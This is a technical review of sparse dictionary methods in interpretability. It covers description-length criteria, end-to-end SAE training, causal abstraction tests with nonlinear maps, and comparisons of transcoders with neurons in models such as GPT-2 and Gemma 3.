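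Description length breaks the tie by using more bits for unusual values. Suppose α = 3 and f₁ has a strength near 1 on a quarter of the inputs where it is active and near 4 on one in 64. Sending the value 1 takes 2 bits and sending 4 takes 6, so the first code is shorter if f₂ and f₃ take the same number of bits. In the Gemma example, f₁ would have a strength of 1 in one code and 1.01 in the other, which would usually round to the same value. The choice would then depend mostly on whether f₂ or f₃ is more common. If f₂ is active ten times as often, identifying it takes about 3.3 fewer bits, even on a text about inability, so the shorter code isn't necessarily a better account of the input.

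Description length does not always single out one explanation, although *Evaluating Explanations* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) says it ensures uniqueness. In the earlier example of three evenly spaced directions in a plane, rotating the directions changes neither the error nor the description length, because each latent still takes each value as often as before.

### Blue squares again

Whether six latents for colors and shapes compress better than nine for their combinations depends heavily on the code. Suppose all nine combinations are equally common and each latent is either on or off, so there are no activation values to send.

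| How the sender describes the active latents | Six latents: bits per input | Nine latents: bits per input |
|---|---|---|
| One color and one shape, or one combination | 2 · log₂ 3 = 3.17 | log₂ 9 = 3.17 |
| Any set of the right size | log₂ 15 = 3.91 | log₂ 9 = 3.17 |
| Each latent separately, on or off | 6 · H(1/3) = 5.51 | 9 · H(1/9) = 4.53 |

The first code uses the fact that no object has two colors or two shapes, and both dictionaries give the same description length. The second allows any of the 15 pairs of latents, including impossible ones such as red and blue, so the six latents take 0.74 bits more. The third code corresponds to independent additivity, and under it the nine latents take 0.98 bits fewer. Requiring that latents make sense separately therefore favors the dictionary with a latent for blue squares, because a code that treats latents separately can't use the fact that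 red excludes blue.

The total description also includes the dictionary. The nine latents need three more directions than the six, which adds 18,432 bits at 768 numbers per direction and 8 bits per number. Under the second code, the six latents therefore give the shorter total description for small datasets, but the nine latents give the shorter one beyond about 25,000 inputs. At 4 bits per number, the switch comes at about 12,500 inputs.

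Under the first code, the six latents give the shorter description however much data there is. The sender must also specify how the latents divide into colors and shapes, but there are only ten ways to split six latents into two groups of three, so this takes less than 4 bits. Which dictionary compresses best therefore depends on the code and, for some codes, on the numerical precision and the amount of data, even though the network is the same in every case.

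### Does the choice of code wash out?

A standard reply to this worry comes from Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that outputs the data. This length depends on the programming language, but the invariance theorem limits how much. For any two general-purpose languages U and V, there is a constant c such that, for all data x,

|K_U(x) − K_V(x)| ≤ c

Any program written in language V also runs in language U if we put an interpreter for V, written in U, in front of it. This adds the length of the interpreter, which doesn't depend on the data, so with enough data the choice of language makes a negligible difference to the total length.

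But the constant matters when two dictionaries have similar description lengths. The three extra directions in the example take 18,432 bits, or about 2.3 kilobytes. An interpreter can easily be longer than that, so the theorem allows the six latents to have the shorter description in one language and the nine latents to have it in another.

The theorem also concerns the shortest program of any kind, while the codes in the table are much more restricted. For the six latents, the first two codes differ by 0.74 bits per input, so the total gap exceeds any constant once there are enough inputs. Allowing any program would remove that gap, but it would also remove most of the difference between the dictionaries. A program could store the six directions and compute the other nine by adding each color to each shape, so the larger dictionary would need only a few extra instructions.

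If any program is allowed, the shortest description of GPT-2's activations probably wouldn't use a sparse dictionary. The sender could transmit GPT-2 itself, at 32 bits for each of its 124 million parameters, and then the text, at under 16 bits per token. For 300 million tokens, this would take about 9 billion bits, compared with some 420 billion for the SAE code, and the receiver could compute the activations exactly. A sparse dictionary is the better choice only if we also require that people can understand its parts, and that requirement doesn't follow from the principle of shortest description.

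Ayonrinde and Jaburi define description length relative to a background theory. They distinguish it from Kolmogorov complexity and from the number of entities in an explanation. They note that explanations can rank differently under different kinds of simplicity, and say that which measure is right for interpretability is an open question.

### Later uses of description length

*Interpretability in Parameter Space* (Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues, 2025) applies the idea to a network's weights instead of its activations. It splits the weights into components that add up to the original network, with only a few needed on any input. In the idealized version, describing each component used on an input takes log₂ C bits to identify it, where C is the number of components, plus α bits for each unit of its rank (roughly, the number of independent directions it acts on). Two rank-1 components that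 are always active together take fewer bits to describe as one rank-2 component, because it only has to be identified once.

How often two components must be active together for merging them to save bits depends on α, the precision in bits. With 1,024 components, if two are active equally often, the formula implies that merging them saves bits when each is active on more than 2α/(10 + 2α) of the inputs where the other is. That is 17% for α = 1, 62% for α = 8 and 86% for α = 32. Braun and colleagues say that α sets the resolution of the decomposition, and that at α = 0 everything merges back into the original network. Their method recovered the known mechanisms of three toy networks up to a small error, which is evidence that such a criterion can find real parts. In a further hand-built network, though, small changes in the training settings led to very different results.

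The dictionary that compresses best can also be the wrong one for an analyst who wants one concept per latent, because it may combine concepts that often occur together. Mencattini, Montagna and Locatello (2026), in *The Rate-Distortion-Polysemanticity Tradeoff in SAEs*, study a simplified model with perpendicular on-or-off concepts. They measure a code's length by its number of active latents, not in bits, and leave out the length of the dictionary's own description. In one of their examples, an SAE has two latents for three concepts, i, j and k. It can use one latent for j and one for k, or replace the latent for j with one for i and j together. Their formula implies that the mixed latent gives a lower error whenever i is present on more than half of the inputs that contain j. They also prove that requiring one concept per latent never shortens the shortest code at a given error, and lengthens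 it whenever the shortest code mixes concepts.

The fullest accounting so far is by Fel, Jacobs and colleagues (2026), in *Structuring Sparsity*, who use description length to compare SAEs with block-sparse dictionaries. These group directions into blocks of b, and a whole block is active or inactive together. A concept that fills a plane can then have one block with b = 2, and it no longer matters how the axes inside the block are rotated. Reconstruction always improves as b increases, so it can't determine the best size. Their code has four parts:

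L(x) = log₂ (G choose k) + L(code) + L(residual) + L(dictionary)/N

The first term is the number of bits needed to identify which k of the G blocks are active. The other terms cover the values inside those blocks, the reconstruction error, and the dictionary itself, which is shared among N activation vectors. Identifying blocks takes far fewer bits than identifying their directions one at a time. With three directions per block, choosing 16 of 8,192 blocks takes about 164 bits, while choosing the same 48 directions individually from all 24,576 takes about 497.

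Fel and colleagues trained 288 dictionaries on DINOv3, an image model. To decide how much error to allow, they rounded the model's activations more and more coarsely. Classification accuracy barely fell until the explained variance dropped to about 0.8, but estimating depth required about 0.9. At the 0.8 level, one kind of block dictionary gave its shortest descriptions with blocks of two to four directions, and another with blocks of one to three. Since a block of one direction is an ordinary latent, the second result is weaker evidence for blocks. Description length also changed little around these minima, and Fel and colleagues regard only the general direction of the effect as reliable.

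They also tested block dictionaries on artificial data built from known curves and surfaces. The blocks recovered 93–97% of the variance of each part, compared with about 53% for a TopK SAE. This is good evidence for grouping directions when the data have this structure. But the test measured recovery of the known parts directly, so it doesn't show that choosing the dictionary with the shortest description would have recovered them.

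## End-to-end training and preserving the network's output

Suppose a network draws animals on request. Its first thirty layers work out from the text what to draw and store the result as fifty variables, such as size, furriness and tail length. Its last thirty layers turn those variables into shapes, without any computation specific to giraffes. If someone set the variables to suitable values, they would draw a unicorn, even if the training data contained none. But an SAE trained on the activations of these last layers would probably find latents for "giraffe" and "elephant", and a larger one might add "fat giraffe".

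The example comes from a comment on the forum LessWrong, whose author argued that SAE latents may describe the data instead of the variables the network computes with. As with the blue squares, a sparsity criterion favors the combinations, because a dictionary of 1,000 animals needs only one active latent per drawing, while a dictionary of attributes needs up to fifty.

One reply in the same discussion was that a language model performs many tasks but only a few at a time. Its dictionary has to cover all of them, so it may not have room for 1,000 animals when fifty attributes would be enough. A network might also need to treat some animals individually, for example to recall a fact about one species that doesn't follow from any shared attribute. Both points are reasonable, but the first again makes the result depend on the size of the dictionary.

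If the aim is to find what the network uses, we can judge a dictionary by its effect on the network's output.

### Three losses for one SAE

Braun, Taylor and colleagues (2024), in *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning*, compared three ways to train an SAE at layer l of a network with L layers. Let a be the activation vector, â its reconstruction and f(a) the latent values. Let y be the network's probabilities for the next token, and ŷ the probabilities it gives when â replaces a. The three losses are:

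local: ‖a − â‖² + φ‖f(a)‖₁

end-to-end: KL(ŷ, y) + φ‖f(a)‖₁

end-to-end with downstream reconstruction: KL(ŷ, y) + φ‖f(a)‖₁ + (β / (L − l)) Σ ‖a_k − â_k‖², summed over the later layers k

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far apart two probability distributions are, and is zero only if they are the same. The network's own weights stay fixed during training. How much a direction matters in the local loss depends on how much the activations vary along it, while in the end-to-end loss it matters only if errors along it change the output.

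Braun and colleagues trained SAEs with 46,080 latents on GPT-2's residual stream at layers 2, 6 and 10, using about 410 million tokens. The table compares SAEs that raise the network's cross-entropy, its average error in predicting the next token, by similar amounts. GPT-2's cross-entropy on this text is 3.139. A rise of 0.144 means the typical probability GPT-2 gives the correct token falls by about 13%.

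| Layer | Training | L0 | Latents in use | Rise in cross-entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Local | 73.5 | 41,000 | 0.016 |
| 2 | End-to-end | 33.4 | 22,000 | 0.020 |
| 2 | With downstream reconstruction | 36.2 | 18,000 | 0.015 |
| 6 | Local | 69.4 | 26,000 | 0.144 |
| 6 | End-to-end | 27.5 | 22,000 | 0.145 |
| 6 | With downstream reconstruction | 36.8 | 15,000 | 0.124 |
| 10 | Local | 162.7 | 33,000 | 0.122 |
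| 10 | End-to-end | 62.3 | 25,000 | 0.131 |
| 10 | With downstream reconstruction | 70.2 | 25,000 | 0.144 |

At roughly matched rises in cross-entropy, the two kinds of end-to-end SAE needed 38–53% as many active latents as the local ones. With equal numbers of active latents on layer 6, they raised cross-entropy less than 45% as much as the local SAE did. The advantage was smaller on layer 10, where a local SAE with 75 active latents raised cross-entropy by 0.202, compared with 0.131 and 0.144 for the slightly sparser end-to-end SAEs in the table. Giving the local SAEs more latents or twice as much data made no noticeable difference.

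Some of this advantage is built in, because end-to-end training almost directly minimizes the rise in cross-entropy. Braun and colleagues reply that this is the right quantity to minimize, since an explanation of a network should account for as much of its performance as possible.

One direction at layer 10 provides stronger evidence. The local SAE had 593 latents in a cluster pointing away from the direction along which the activations vary most, while the SAE with downstream reconstruction had two. When the experimenters replaced the activation's component along that direction with its value from another text, at every position after the first, the output diverged by only 0.01. This was the smallest effect among the 30 leading directions they tested. The local SAE therefore used hundreds of latents to represent variation that hardly affects GPT-2's output. But those latents account for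 only about 7% of the difference in dictionary size at that layer.

The end-to-end dictionaries also seem to split features less. At layer 6, the average cosine similarity between a latent and its nearest neighbor was 0.17 higher in the local SAE than in the end-to-end SAE, and 0.04 higher than in the SAE with downstream reconstruction. The local SAE had separate latents for "by" in phrases such as "led by", "killed by" and "stop by", while the SAE with downstream reconstruction had latents that responded to "by" or "from" in many contexts. But in one region of the dictionaries, where most latents were for the marker between documents, the SAE with downstream reconstruction had 48 latents and the local SAE had two.

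At similar L0, the automated interpretability scores of local SAEs and SAEs trained with downstream reconstruction didn't differ detectably, based on about 200 sampled latents per SAE. At similar cross-entropy, the SAEs with downstream reconstruction scored 0.08 higher at layer 2 and 0.10 higher at layer 6, with no clear difference at layer 10. They were also much sparser in that comparison, which may explain the higher scores.

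### A short fine-tune does most of the work

End-to-end training took Braun and colleagues two to three and a half times as long as local training. Karvonen (2025), in *Revisiting End-To-End Sparse Autoencoder Training*, found a cheaper way to get a similar benefit. The SAE trains on reconstruction error as usual, and the KL term joins the loss only for the last 25 million tokens. This removed 20–50% of the rise in cross-entropy. On Gemma-2-2B, it matched or beat full end-to-end training with 40, 80 or 160 active latents, though not with 20. (Unlike in the earlier experiments, the end-to-end loss here kept the reconstruction error at the SAE's own layer.)

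Karvonen got more than half of the benefit from a rank-2 update to the SAE's weights, which can shift the 65,000 decoder directions only within one shared plane. Most of the gain therefore doesn't require a new set of latents, and two dictionaries with nearly the same latents can differ a good deal in how well they preserve the output.

SAEs trained end-to-end from the start had cross-entropy similar to that of fine-tuned SAEs but did notably worse on several SAEBench tests, including those for absorption and causal editing. Karvonen suggests that they may have found fundamentally different features that preserve the output about equally well. Chanin's audit found that the tests are noisy, and Karvonen grants that they may favor tidy latents over the ones the network uses. But if the difference is real, preserving the output isn't enough to single out one dictionary.

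### The same output by another route

Braun and colleagues raised the main objection to their own method, which is that the network might produce the same output from the reconstruction through a different internal computation. Suppose the next layer has two neurons, each of which copies one coordinate of the activation vector (x₁, x₂) if it is positive, and the network's output is their sum. The activation (2, 1) gives neuron values of 2 and 1 and an output of 3. A reconstruction of (1, 2) gives the same output from neuron values of 1 and 2.

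An SAE can preserve this output with a single latent. If the latent has direction (1, 0) and value x₁ + x₂, the SAE replaces (2, 1) with (3, 0). The output is still 3, but the second neuron now contributes nothing. A latent in the direction (0, 1) would work equally well and be just as sparse, if sparsity is measured by the number of active latents. An L1 penalty would be lower for the diagonal direction, which gives (1.5, 1.5) and changes the values of both neurons. The KL divergence is zero in all these cases.

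Something like this probably happened in GPT-2. The end-to-end SAEs reproduced the activations of later layers much less accurately than the local SAEs did, even though their effect on the output was similar. Part of the error was only a difference in scale. At layer 6, the end-to-end reconstructions averaged 31% of the original vectors' length at positions after the first token, and GPT-2 rescales the residual stream before each layer processes it. Correcting for length reduced the error considerably, but the overall pattern remained.

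End-to-end SAEs trained with different seeds also learned quite different latents, while the local SAEs and those with downstream reconstruction learned similar ones each time. We would expect this if many dictionaries lead to the same output through different activations in later layers.

Downstream reconstruction limits this freedom. In the two-neuron example, it penalizes the change in neuron values from (2, 1) to (3, 0), and an exact match needs two latents. In GPT-2, it brought the errors in later layers close to those of the local SAEs while keeping most of the gain in sparsity. It is the best of the three losses for an analyst who cares about the network's internal steps.

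But the giraffe argument still applies to end-to-end training. The dictionary of animals reconstructs every activation exactly, so every later layer and the output stay the same. It has no error under any of the three losses, and its sparsity penalty is lower than the attribute dictionary's. If the drawing layers ignored some of the fifty variables, end-to-end training would let the SAE drop them, but its latents could still be animals. To tell the two dictionaries apart, an analyst has to make a change that never occurs in the data, such as raising furriness while keeping everything else the same.

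### When every algorithm fits every network

Causal abstraction is a framework for tests of this kind. The analyst proposes an algorithm with intermediate variables and checks whether swapping a variable's value inside the network has the effect the algorithm predicts. To test for a furriness variable, we could run the drawing network on "bear" and "frog", copy the part of the activation that supposedly holds furriness from the first run into the second, and see whether the network draws a furry frog. Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of swaps that give the predicted output.

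The variable needn't lie in particular neurons, so researchers usually train an invertible map φ that turns an activation vector into new coordinates. They swap some of the coordinates and convert back:

h_new = φ⁻¹(φ(h), with the chosen coordinates taken from φ(h′))

Here h and h′ are the activations on the two inputs. In most work, φ is a rotation or another linear map, but the definition of causal abstraction doesn't require φ to be linear.

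Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) prove in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that without such a restriction, any algorithm for a task matches any network that solves it. They assume that the possible inputs are countable, that at every layer different inputs give different activations and each output has some activation that can produce it, and that the network has enough neurons and layers to fit the algorithm's steps. Each activation then identifies its input, so a sufficiently complicated φ can compute the algorithm's variables from it. After the swap, φ⁻¹ can return an activation that makes the network give the predicted answer, so the test succeeds even if only φ, and not the network, contains the algorithm.

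Sutter and colleagues also show that training can find such maps. Their language task uses sentences like "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", where the right answer is "Juana". The proposed algorithm's one intermediate variable records the order of the names. With a flexible nonlinear map, the swap test reached 100% accuracy on Pythia models with random weights. The map also aligned the algorithm with trained models of 31 and 70 million parameters, which never learned the task.

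Flexible maps sometimes fail. On a second task, deciding whether two pairs of inputs are both equal or both unequal, one proposed algorithm stayed near 50% under every kind of map, apparently because the nonlinear map was too small. In the language task, a map trained on one set of names failed on new names. Testing on new kinds of input is therefore a useful safeguard, although the maps did generalize to new examples of the kind they were trained on.

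In the 410-million-parameter model, the accuracy of linear maps rose during training roughly as the model learned the task, while an eight-layer nonlinear map was nearly perfect from the start. This suggests that the linear maps were detecting something the model had learned. Sutter and colleagues share this intuition but say they can't justify it formally. Even linear maps sometimes scored higher than the model did on the task.

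An SAE's decoder is linear, so the theorem doesn't imply that every dictionary passes a causal test. It does show that such a test is informative only when combined with an assumption about how networks store variables. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) reports that no pretrained language model is known to store a causal variable nonlinearly, which gives linear maps some empirical support. It also notes that neuroscientists disagree about whether linear maps from brain activity to computational models are too permissive or too restrictive.

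Restricting the map doesn't guarantee a unique answer either. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons to compute XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. The network was small enough for them to list its possible explanations. They found 85 subnetworks that computed XOR perfectly on their own, and each had an average of 536 consistent ways to read its neurons as logic gates. For two candidate algorithms, they also found 159 ways to place them in the network that passed every swap test.

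Many of these explanations differ only in which neurons hold a given gate, so fewer distinct algorithms fit than the counts suggest. But both candidate algorithms passed, and they can't both be the one the network uses. The number of explanations grew with the size of the network and fell when the network had to learn several tasks at once, up to about four. Large language models learn very many tasks, which may reduce the number of alternative explanations, but nobody can list their explanations to check.

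### Inputs, outputs and interventions

Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that a claim about a network's internals is clear only if the researcher specifies the quantity of interest, the permitted interventions and the evidence that would distinguish one explanation from another. For a dictionary that preserves the network's output, the analyst therefore still has to make three main choices.

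How much a direction affects the network's output depends on the inputs the analyst chooses. Braun and colleagues trained and tested on web text, so the direction that hardly mattered at layer 10 could matter for text that is rare on the web. Testing the drawing network on the animals in its training data can't distinguish the two dictionaries, but requesting an unfamiliar combination of attributes might.

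KL divergence averaged over tokens gives little weight to rare behavior. If an SAE loses a latent that is needed on one token in 100,000, and the divergence on that token rises by 5, the average rises by only 0.00005. That is far below the rises in cross-entropy in the table, so training on this average does little to preserve the latent. An analyst studying that behavior would need a different measure and might prefer a different dictionary.

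Finally, end-to-end training uses only one of many possible interventions. It replaces the whole activation vector with its reconstruction, so it doesn't test what any single latent does. To test a single latent, an analyst can set it to zero, to its average or to its value on another input, and the results may differ. Joshi and colleagues point out that even when intervening on a part changes a behavior, this doesn't show that the part is necessary for the behavior, or that no other part could produce the same change.

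Preserving the output also can't be the only requirement, since the unmodified neurons preserve it perfectly. Neurons can also do better on this measure than transcoders, which are sparse dictionaries trained to predict a layer's output from its input. Some preference for simplicity is needed too, and in end-to-end training that preference is still the sparsity penalty that favors giraffes.

One reply to the giraffe argument is to decompose the weights instead of the activations. The drawing layers have weights for turning size and furriness into shapes but none for giraffes, so a decomposition of the weights should be less likely to produce a giraffe. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Braun, Clive-Griffin and Sharkey, 2026) describes a successor to the method in *Interpretability in Parameter Space* and applies it to a language model with 67 million parameters. The new method also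 requires that the components not needed on an input can be removed in any combination, including combinations chosen to do the most damage. Shi and colleagues report that the number of components in use stayed at roughly 6,500–7,000 when the number available varied eightfold, while transcoders used more latents whenever more were available. This encouraging result suggests that the analyst's choice of size matters less. But a determined search still found supposedly unnecessary components whose partial removal changed the output drastically. The analyst also still has choices to make, because the method relies on KL divergence, a chosen set of inputs and a penalty on the number of necessary components.

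## Transcoders and neurons

End-to-end training compares the network's final output with and without the dictionary, so a dictionary can pass by reaching the same output along a different route. A transcoder faces a stricter test because it has to reproduce what a single layer does. Researchers usually train transcoders on feedforward layers, also called MLPs. In its simplest form, such a layer turns an input vector x into

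y = V_out ReLU(V_in x)

Each row of V_in is the input pattern that one neuron detects. The matching column of V_out is the vector that the neuron adds to the residual stream when it is active.

An SAE for the layer's output and a transcoder for the layer have the same parts and the same target. As Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, point out, they differ only in the training objective:

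SAE: ŷ = W_dec σ(W_enc y + b_enc) + b_dec

transcoder: ŷ = W_dec σ(W_enc x + b_enc) + b_dec

loss for both: ‖y − ŷ‖² + λ‖z‖₁, where z is the list of latent values

The SAE's encoder receives y and only needs to produce a sparse code for it, so the SAE's loss depends only on the distribution of outputs. If two layers produced the same outputs from their inputs by entirely different rules, the best SAE would be the same for both. A transcoder's encoder must determine from x which latents should be active, so each latent amounts to a hypothesis that the layer outputs a particular vector when a particular pattern appears in its input.

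This also makes connections between layers easier to read. Suppose a latent in one transcoder has value z and decoder direction d, and a latent in a later layer's transcoder has encoder direction e. The earlier latent then contributes z(d · e) directly to the later one, and only z depends on the input. With SAEs, the effect passes through the feedforward layer in between, and its size varies with the input. Dunefsky and colleagues used the same kind of product to see which tokens would activate a latent in GPT-2's first layer, without running the model on any text. The top tokens were "oglu", "owsky", "zyk", "chenko" and "kowski", which are mostly endings of Polish and other European surnames.

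Transcoders have a harder task than SAEs, and substituting them into a model raises its loss more. Paulo, Shabalin and Belrose (2025), in *Transcoders Beat Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability*, tested both in Pythia-160M with 64 active latents. The SAE raised the model's cross-entropy by 0.79% and the transcoder by 1.46%. Adding a linear map from the layer's input to its output, W_skip x, reduced the transcoder's increase to 0.59%. But this skip connection isn't sparse, and the part of the layer's computation that it handles no longer appears in the dictionary. Transcoders also showed about as much feature absorption as SAEs, though the measurements were noisy. This isn't surprising, since the sparsity penalty is the same.

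### A network with known parts

To find out whether the stricter objective leads to better latents, researchers need a network whose parts they know. Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026), in *Sparse Transformer*, trained one on short children's stories. It has five layers and a residual stream of 256 dimensions. Each feedforward layer has 8,192 neurons but keeps only the eight most active ones for each token:

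y = V_out TopK(ReLU(V_in x))

The layer's output is therefore exactly a sum of eight vectors from a known list of 8,192. The neurons are also fairly easy to interpret. Given a written description of a neuron, a language model could tell examples that activate it from examples that don't 87% of the time, compared with 61% for neurons in an ordinary network with the same loss and 50% for guessing.

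Korznikov and colleagues then trained an SAE and a transcoder on one layer, both with 8,192 latents and eight active. For each true output vector, they found the most similar decoder direction. The cosine similarity averaged 0.709 for the transcoder and 0.465 for the SAE. Random directions would average about 0.24. The transcoder's reconstruction error was also lower, at 1.0% of the variance compared with 3.8% for the SAE.

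The SAE has some apparent advantages here. Every output is a sparse sum of the true vectors with nonnegative weights, and the SAE has exactly as many latents as there are true vectors, so it could have learned the correct dictionary. It also receives as input the output it has to reconstruct.

Repeating the comparison with other settings, and three seeds for each, gave the same ranking:

| Setting | Transcoder: similarity | SAE: similarity | Transcoder: error | SAE: error |
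|---|---|---|---|---|
| TopK, 8 active | 0.709 | 0.464 | 0.009 | 0.036 |
| TopK, 4 active | 0.661 | 0.378 | 0.024 | 0.068 |
| TopK, 16 active | 0.720 | 0.469 | 0.007 | 0.025 |
| BatchTopK, 8 active | 0.701 | 0.411 | 0.010 | 0.045 |
| Matryoshka, 8 active | 0.559 | 0.365 | 0.036 | 0.053 |

The transcoder's lower error doesn't explain its better recovery. With four active latents, the transcoder has almost the same error as the SAE with 16, but its similarity score is 0.661, compared with 0.469 for the SAE. Korznikov and colleagues conclude that an SAE can reconstruct outputs well using geometrically convenient directions that the layer doesn't use, while a transcoder has less freedom to do so.

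Another explanation is that the SAE's encoder is too weak. As with the artificial data built from random directions, a one-step encoder may pick the wrong latents even if the decoder directions are correct. The transcoder reads x, and each of its latents detects a pattern there with a single linear readout, as each of the layer's own neurons does. Changing the number of active latents or the rule for selecting them doesn't remove this similarity. Testing an SAE with a stronger encoder would help show how much of the gap is due to the objective. *DifFRACT* (Mazur, Konovalova and Alanov, 2026) compared transcoders with SAEs of identical architecture in an image generator and found that the transcoders only matched or slightly beat the SAEs in the trade-off between sparsity and reconstruction.

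The transcoder's own score could also be higher. Its similarity of 0.709 is an angle of about 45 degrees, even though a transcoder with the layer's exact weights would have no error. The test covers only one small network, whose designers made its neurons sparse, so it doesn't show that ordinary networks have parts like these to recover.

### Right output, wrong mechanism

A research note in the Transformer Circuits Thread, Anthropic's series of interpretability articles, explains why a transcoder's mechanism can't differ too much from the network's. The transcoder replaces the network one step at a time, and each step has to give the right result. Similarly, two sorting algorithms whose memory had to match after every operation would probably have to be the same algorithm. But the note also describes a toy problem with absolute values and repeated data in which a transcoder uses a different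 mechanism.

A layer with two inputs shows how this can happen. Suppose the layer returns (|x₁|, |x₂|), using one neuron for each sign of each input. Most inputs have one coordinate at zero and the other between −1 and 1, but the point (1, 1) also occurs very often, and the layer uses two neurons on it. A transcoder can copy all four neurons and add a fifth latent with value √2(x₁ + x₂ − 1) and direction (1, 1)/√2. This latent alone gives the correct output, (1, 1), when the input is (1, 1), and it is off on every other input.

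The transcoder now has zero error with one active latent per input, so it is sparser than the layer itself. But it responds wrongly to a small change in the input. If x₁ rises to 1.1, the layer returns (1.1, 1) and the transcoder returns (1.1, 1.1). This latent is like the one for blue squares, and training the transcoder to predict the layer's output from its input doesn't rule it out.

The Jacobian detects the difference. It is the matrix that lists how much each output changes for a small change in each input, and it gives the layer's local linear map:

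MLP(x + δ) ≈ MLP(x) + Jδ

A transcoder's Jacobian is the sum, over active latents, of the outer product of each latent's decoder and encoder directions, J = Σ dᵢeᵢᵀ. Researchers compare two Jacobians by flattening each into a vector and computing the cosine similarity, which they call Jacobian alignment. At (1, 1), the layer's Jacobian has rows (1, 0) and (0, 1), while both rows of the transcoder's Jacobian are (1, 1). Their alignment is 2/(√2 · 2), or about 0.71.

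### Latents that copy neurons

Nobody has a list of the true parts of an ordinary language model, but a layer's neurons are one candidate. In *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026) checked how many transcoder latents are copies of neurons.

The models Shabalin and Piotrowski studied use gated feedforward layers, where each neuron has two input vectors, g and u. For an input x, the neuron's value is roughly (g · x)(u · x) when g · x is large and positive, and close to zero when g · x is very negative. Strong positive values occur mainly for inputs along g + u, and strong negative values for inputs along g − u. A neuron therefore acts as two units with opposite output vectors, and they count each sign separately. They call a transcoder latent a neuron feature if its encoder and decoder directions both have a cosine above a threshold of 0.6 or 0.7 with the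 corresponding directions of the same neuron.

In four Gemma 3 models, two-thirds of the way through the network and with the threshold at 0.6, neuron features made up a minority of the dictionary but most of its activity:

| Model | Share of latents | Share of activations |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 5.9% | 57.9% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 8.9% | 63.8% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 15.6% | 73.7% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 37.1% | 82.8% |

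The share of latents grows mostly because larger models have more neurons while the transcoders stay the same size. The share of activations depends on the threshold and the layers. At a threshold of 0.7, the average share over the second half of each network ranged from 14% to 59% across 13 public transcoders and exceeded 50% in seven of them. It was usually lower in the first half of the network.

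The neuron features also account for nearly all of the transcoder's Jacobian alignment. On Gemma 3 4B, the whole transcoder and the neuron features alone each had an alignment of about 0.3 with the layer, while the other latents alone scored about 0.05. A sparse transcoder can't score perfectly, because a sum over about 50 active latents can't reproduce every direction in which the layer responds. But in late layers, keeping an equal number of the most active neurons scored 0.1–0.2 higher than the transcoders did.

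The test doesn't seem to favor neuron features by definition, even though the layer's Jacobian is itself a sum over neurons. In the absolute-value layer, the latent that combines two neurons has an alignment of 0.71, the same as an exact copy of either neuron would have. If the other latents in Gemma were clean combinations of a few neurons, they should have scored well above 0.05. However, the test covers only small changes to the input, and Shabalin and Piotrowski didn't test whether the match holds under larger interventions.

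### Recurrence across seeds

Like SAE latents, transcoder latents often change with the random seed. Shabalin and Piotrowski trained pairs of TopK transcoders on one layer of Gemma 3 4B and counted a latent as stable if the other transcoder in the pair had a latent with cosine similarity above 0.7 to it for both the encoder and decoder vectors.

| Latents in the dictionary | Stable | Neuron features | Both |
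|---|---|---|---|
| 32,000 | 9,800 | 8,100 | 7,600 |
| 256,000 | 20,400 | 14,200 | 12,600 |
| 1 million | 22,000 | 11,500 | 10,500 |

A dictionary of a million latents contained only about 22,000 stable ones. The layer has 10,240 neurons, or 20,480 if each sign counts separately, so the transcoder found barely more stable latents than the layer has signed neurons. The two sets overlap only partly, since slightly fewer than half of the stable latents in the largest dictionary were neuron features. However, 91% of neuron features recurred, compared with only about 1% of the other latents.

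The number of stable latents that aren't neuron features depends heavily on the training method. In a JumpReLU transcoder with about 262,000 latents, 67,000 were stable and only 13,000 were neuron features, so more than 50,000 recurred without matching any neuron. These latents are the best evidence in the data that transcoders reliably find something beyond neurons, but Shabalin and Piotrowski don't explain what they are.

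In the TopK transcoders, many of the other latents hardly moved during training. The encoder directions of neuron features ended up nearly perpendicular to their random starting values, while those of other latents kept a median cosine of 0.48 with theirs. This remaining random component can't fully explain why a typical latent fails to recur across runs. If two runs learned the same direction and each added its own random component of that size, the results would still have a cosine of about 0.77, above the threshold. For latents that stayed closer to their starting values, the random component would be large enough to explain the failure. In a JumpReLU transcoder, most latents that were still active had moved a long way, whether or not they matched a neuron.

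The analyst's choice of starting values also affects the resulting dictionary. When Shabalin and Piotrowski initialized the encoder directions to those of the neurons, training reached the same loss faster, and 92% of latents ended with an encoder direction whose cosine similarity to some neuron's was above 0.5, compared with 11% from a random start. So two very different sets of encoder directions can predict the layer's output about equally well.

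### Removing the latents for addition

Recurrence and alignment don't show that the network relies on a latent. Shi and colleagues rank claims about a feature, from claims that it is present in the activations to claims that it explains the computation. The strongest claims require an intervention that changes behavior.

Shabalin and Piotrowski ran one on addition in Llama 3.1 8B. Feucht and colleagues had previously traced this skill to 28 neurons in a single layer, and setting them to zero cuts accuracy from 94.3% to 23.6%. In a public transcoder for the layer, 87 latents write to the same small subspace as those neurons. Subtracting these latents' contributions from the layer's output cut accuracy almost as much, to 30.6%.

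Of the 87 latents, 63 have decoder directions close to those of the addition neurons. Removing only these lowered accuracy to 75.2%. Removing only the other 24 had no noticeable effect, and Shabalin and Piotrowski regard them as artifacts of incomplete training. But removing all 87 lowered accuracy by 45 percentage points more than removing the 63 did, so the 24 do affect accuracy once the others are gone. The experiment shows that the transcoder represents the addition neurons fairly well as a group, but it is weaker evidence that latents unlike those neurons have no effect.

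### What neurons miss

Transcoders reconstruct a layer's output with much less error than neurons do. Keeping only the most active neurons in Gemma 3 4B gives an error larger than the variance of the layer's output, which is worse than always guessing the average. Shabalin and Piotrowski lowered this error by training a linear map on the output of the remaining neurons. The error was still well above that of transcoders, but the network's predictions stayed closer to the original network's than they did with transcoders.

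They take this as a sign that much of what transcoders reconstruct doesn't affect the network's behavior. The comparison isn't quite even, because the linear map was trained with a KL term that rewards preserving the network's predictions, and the public transcoders had no such fine-tuning. Karvonen's experiments with SAEs showed how much a short fine-tune of that kind can help.

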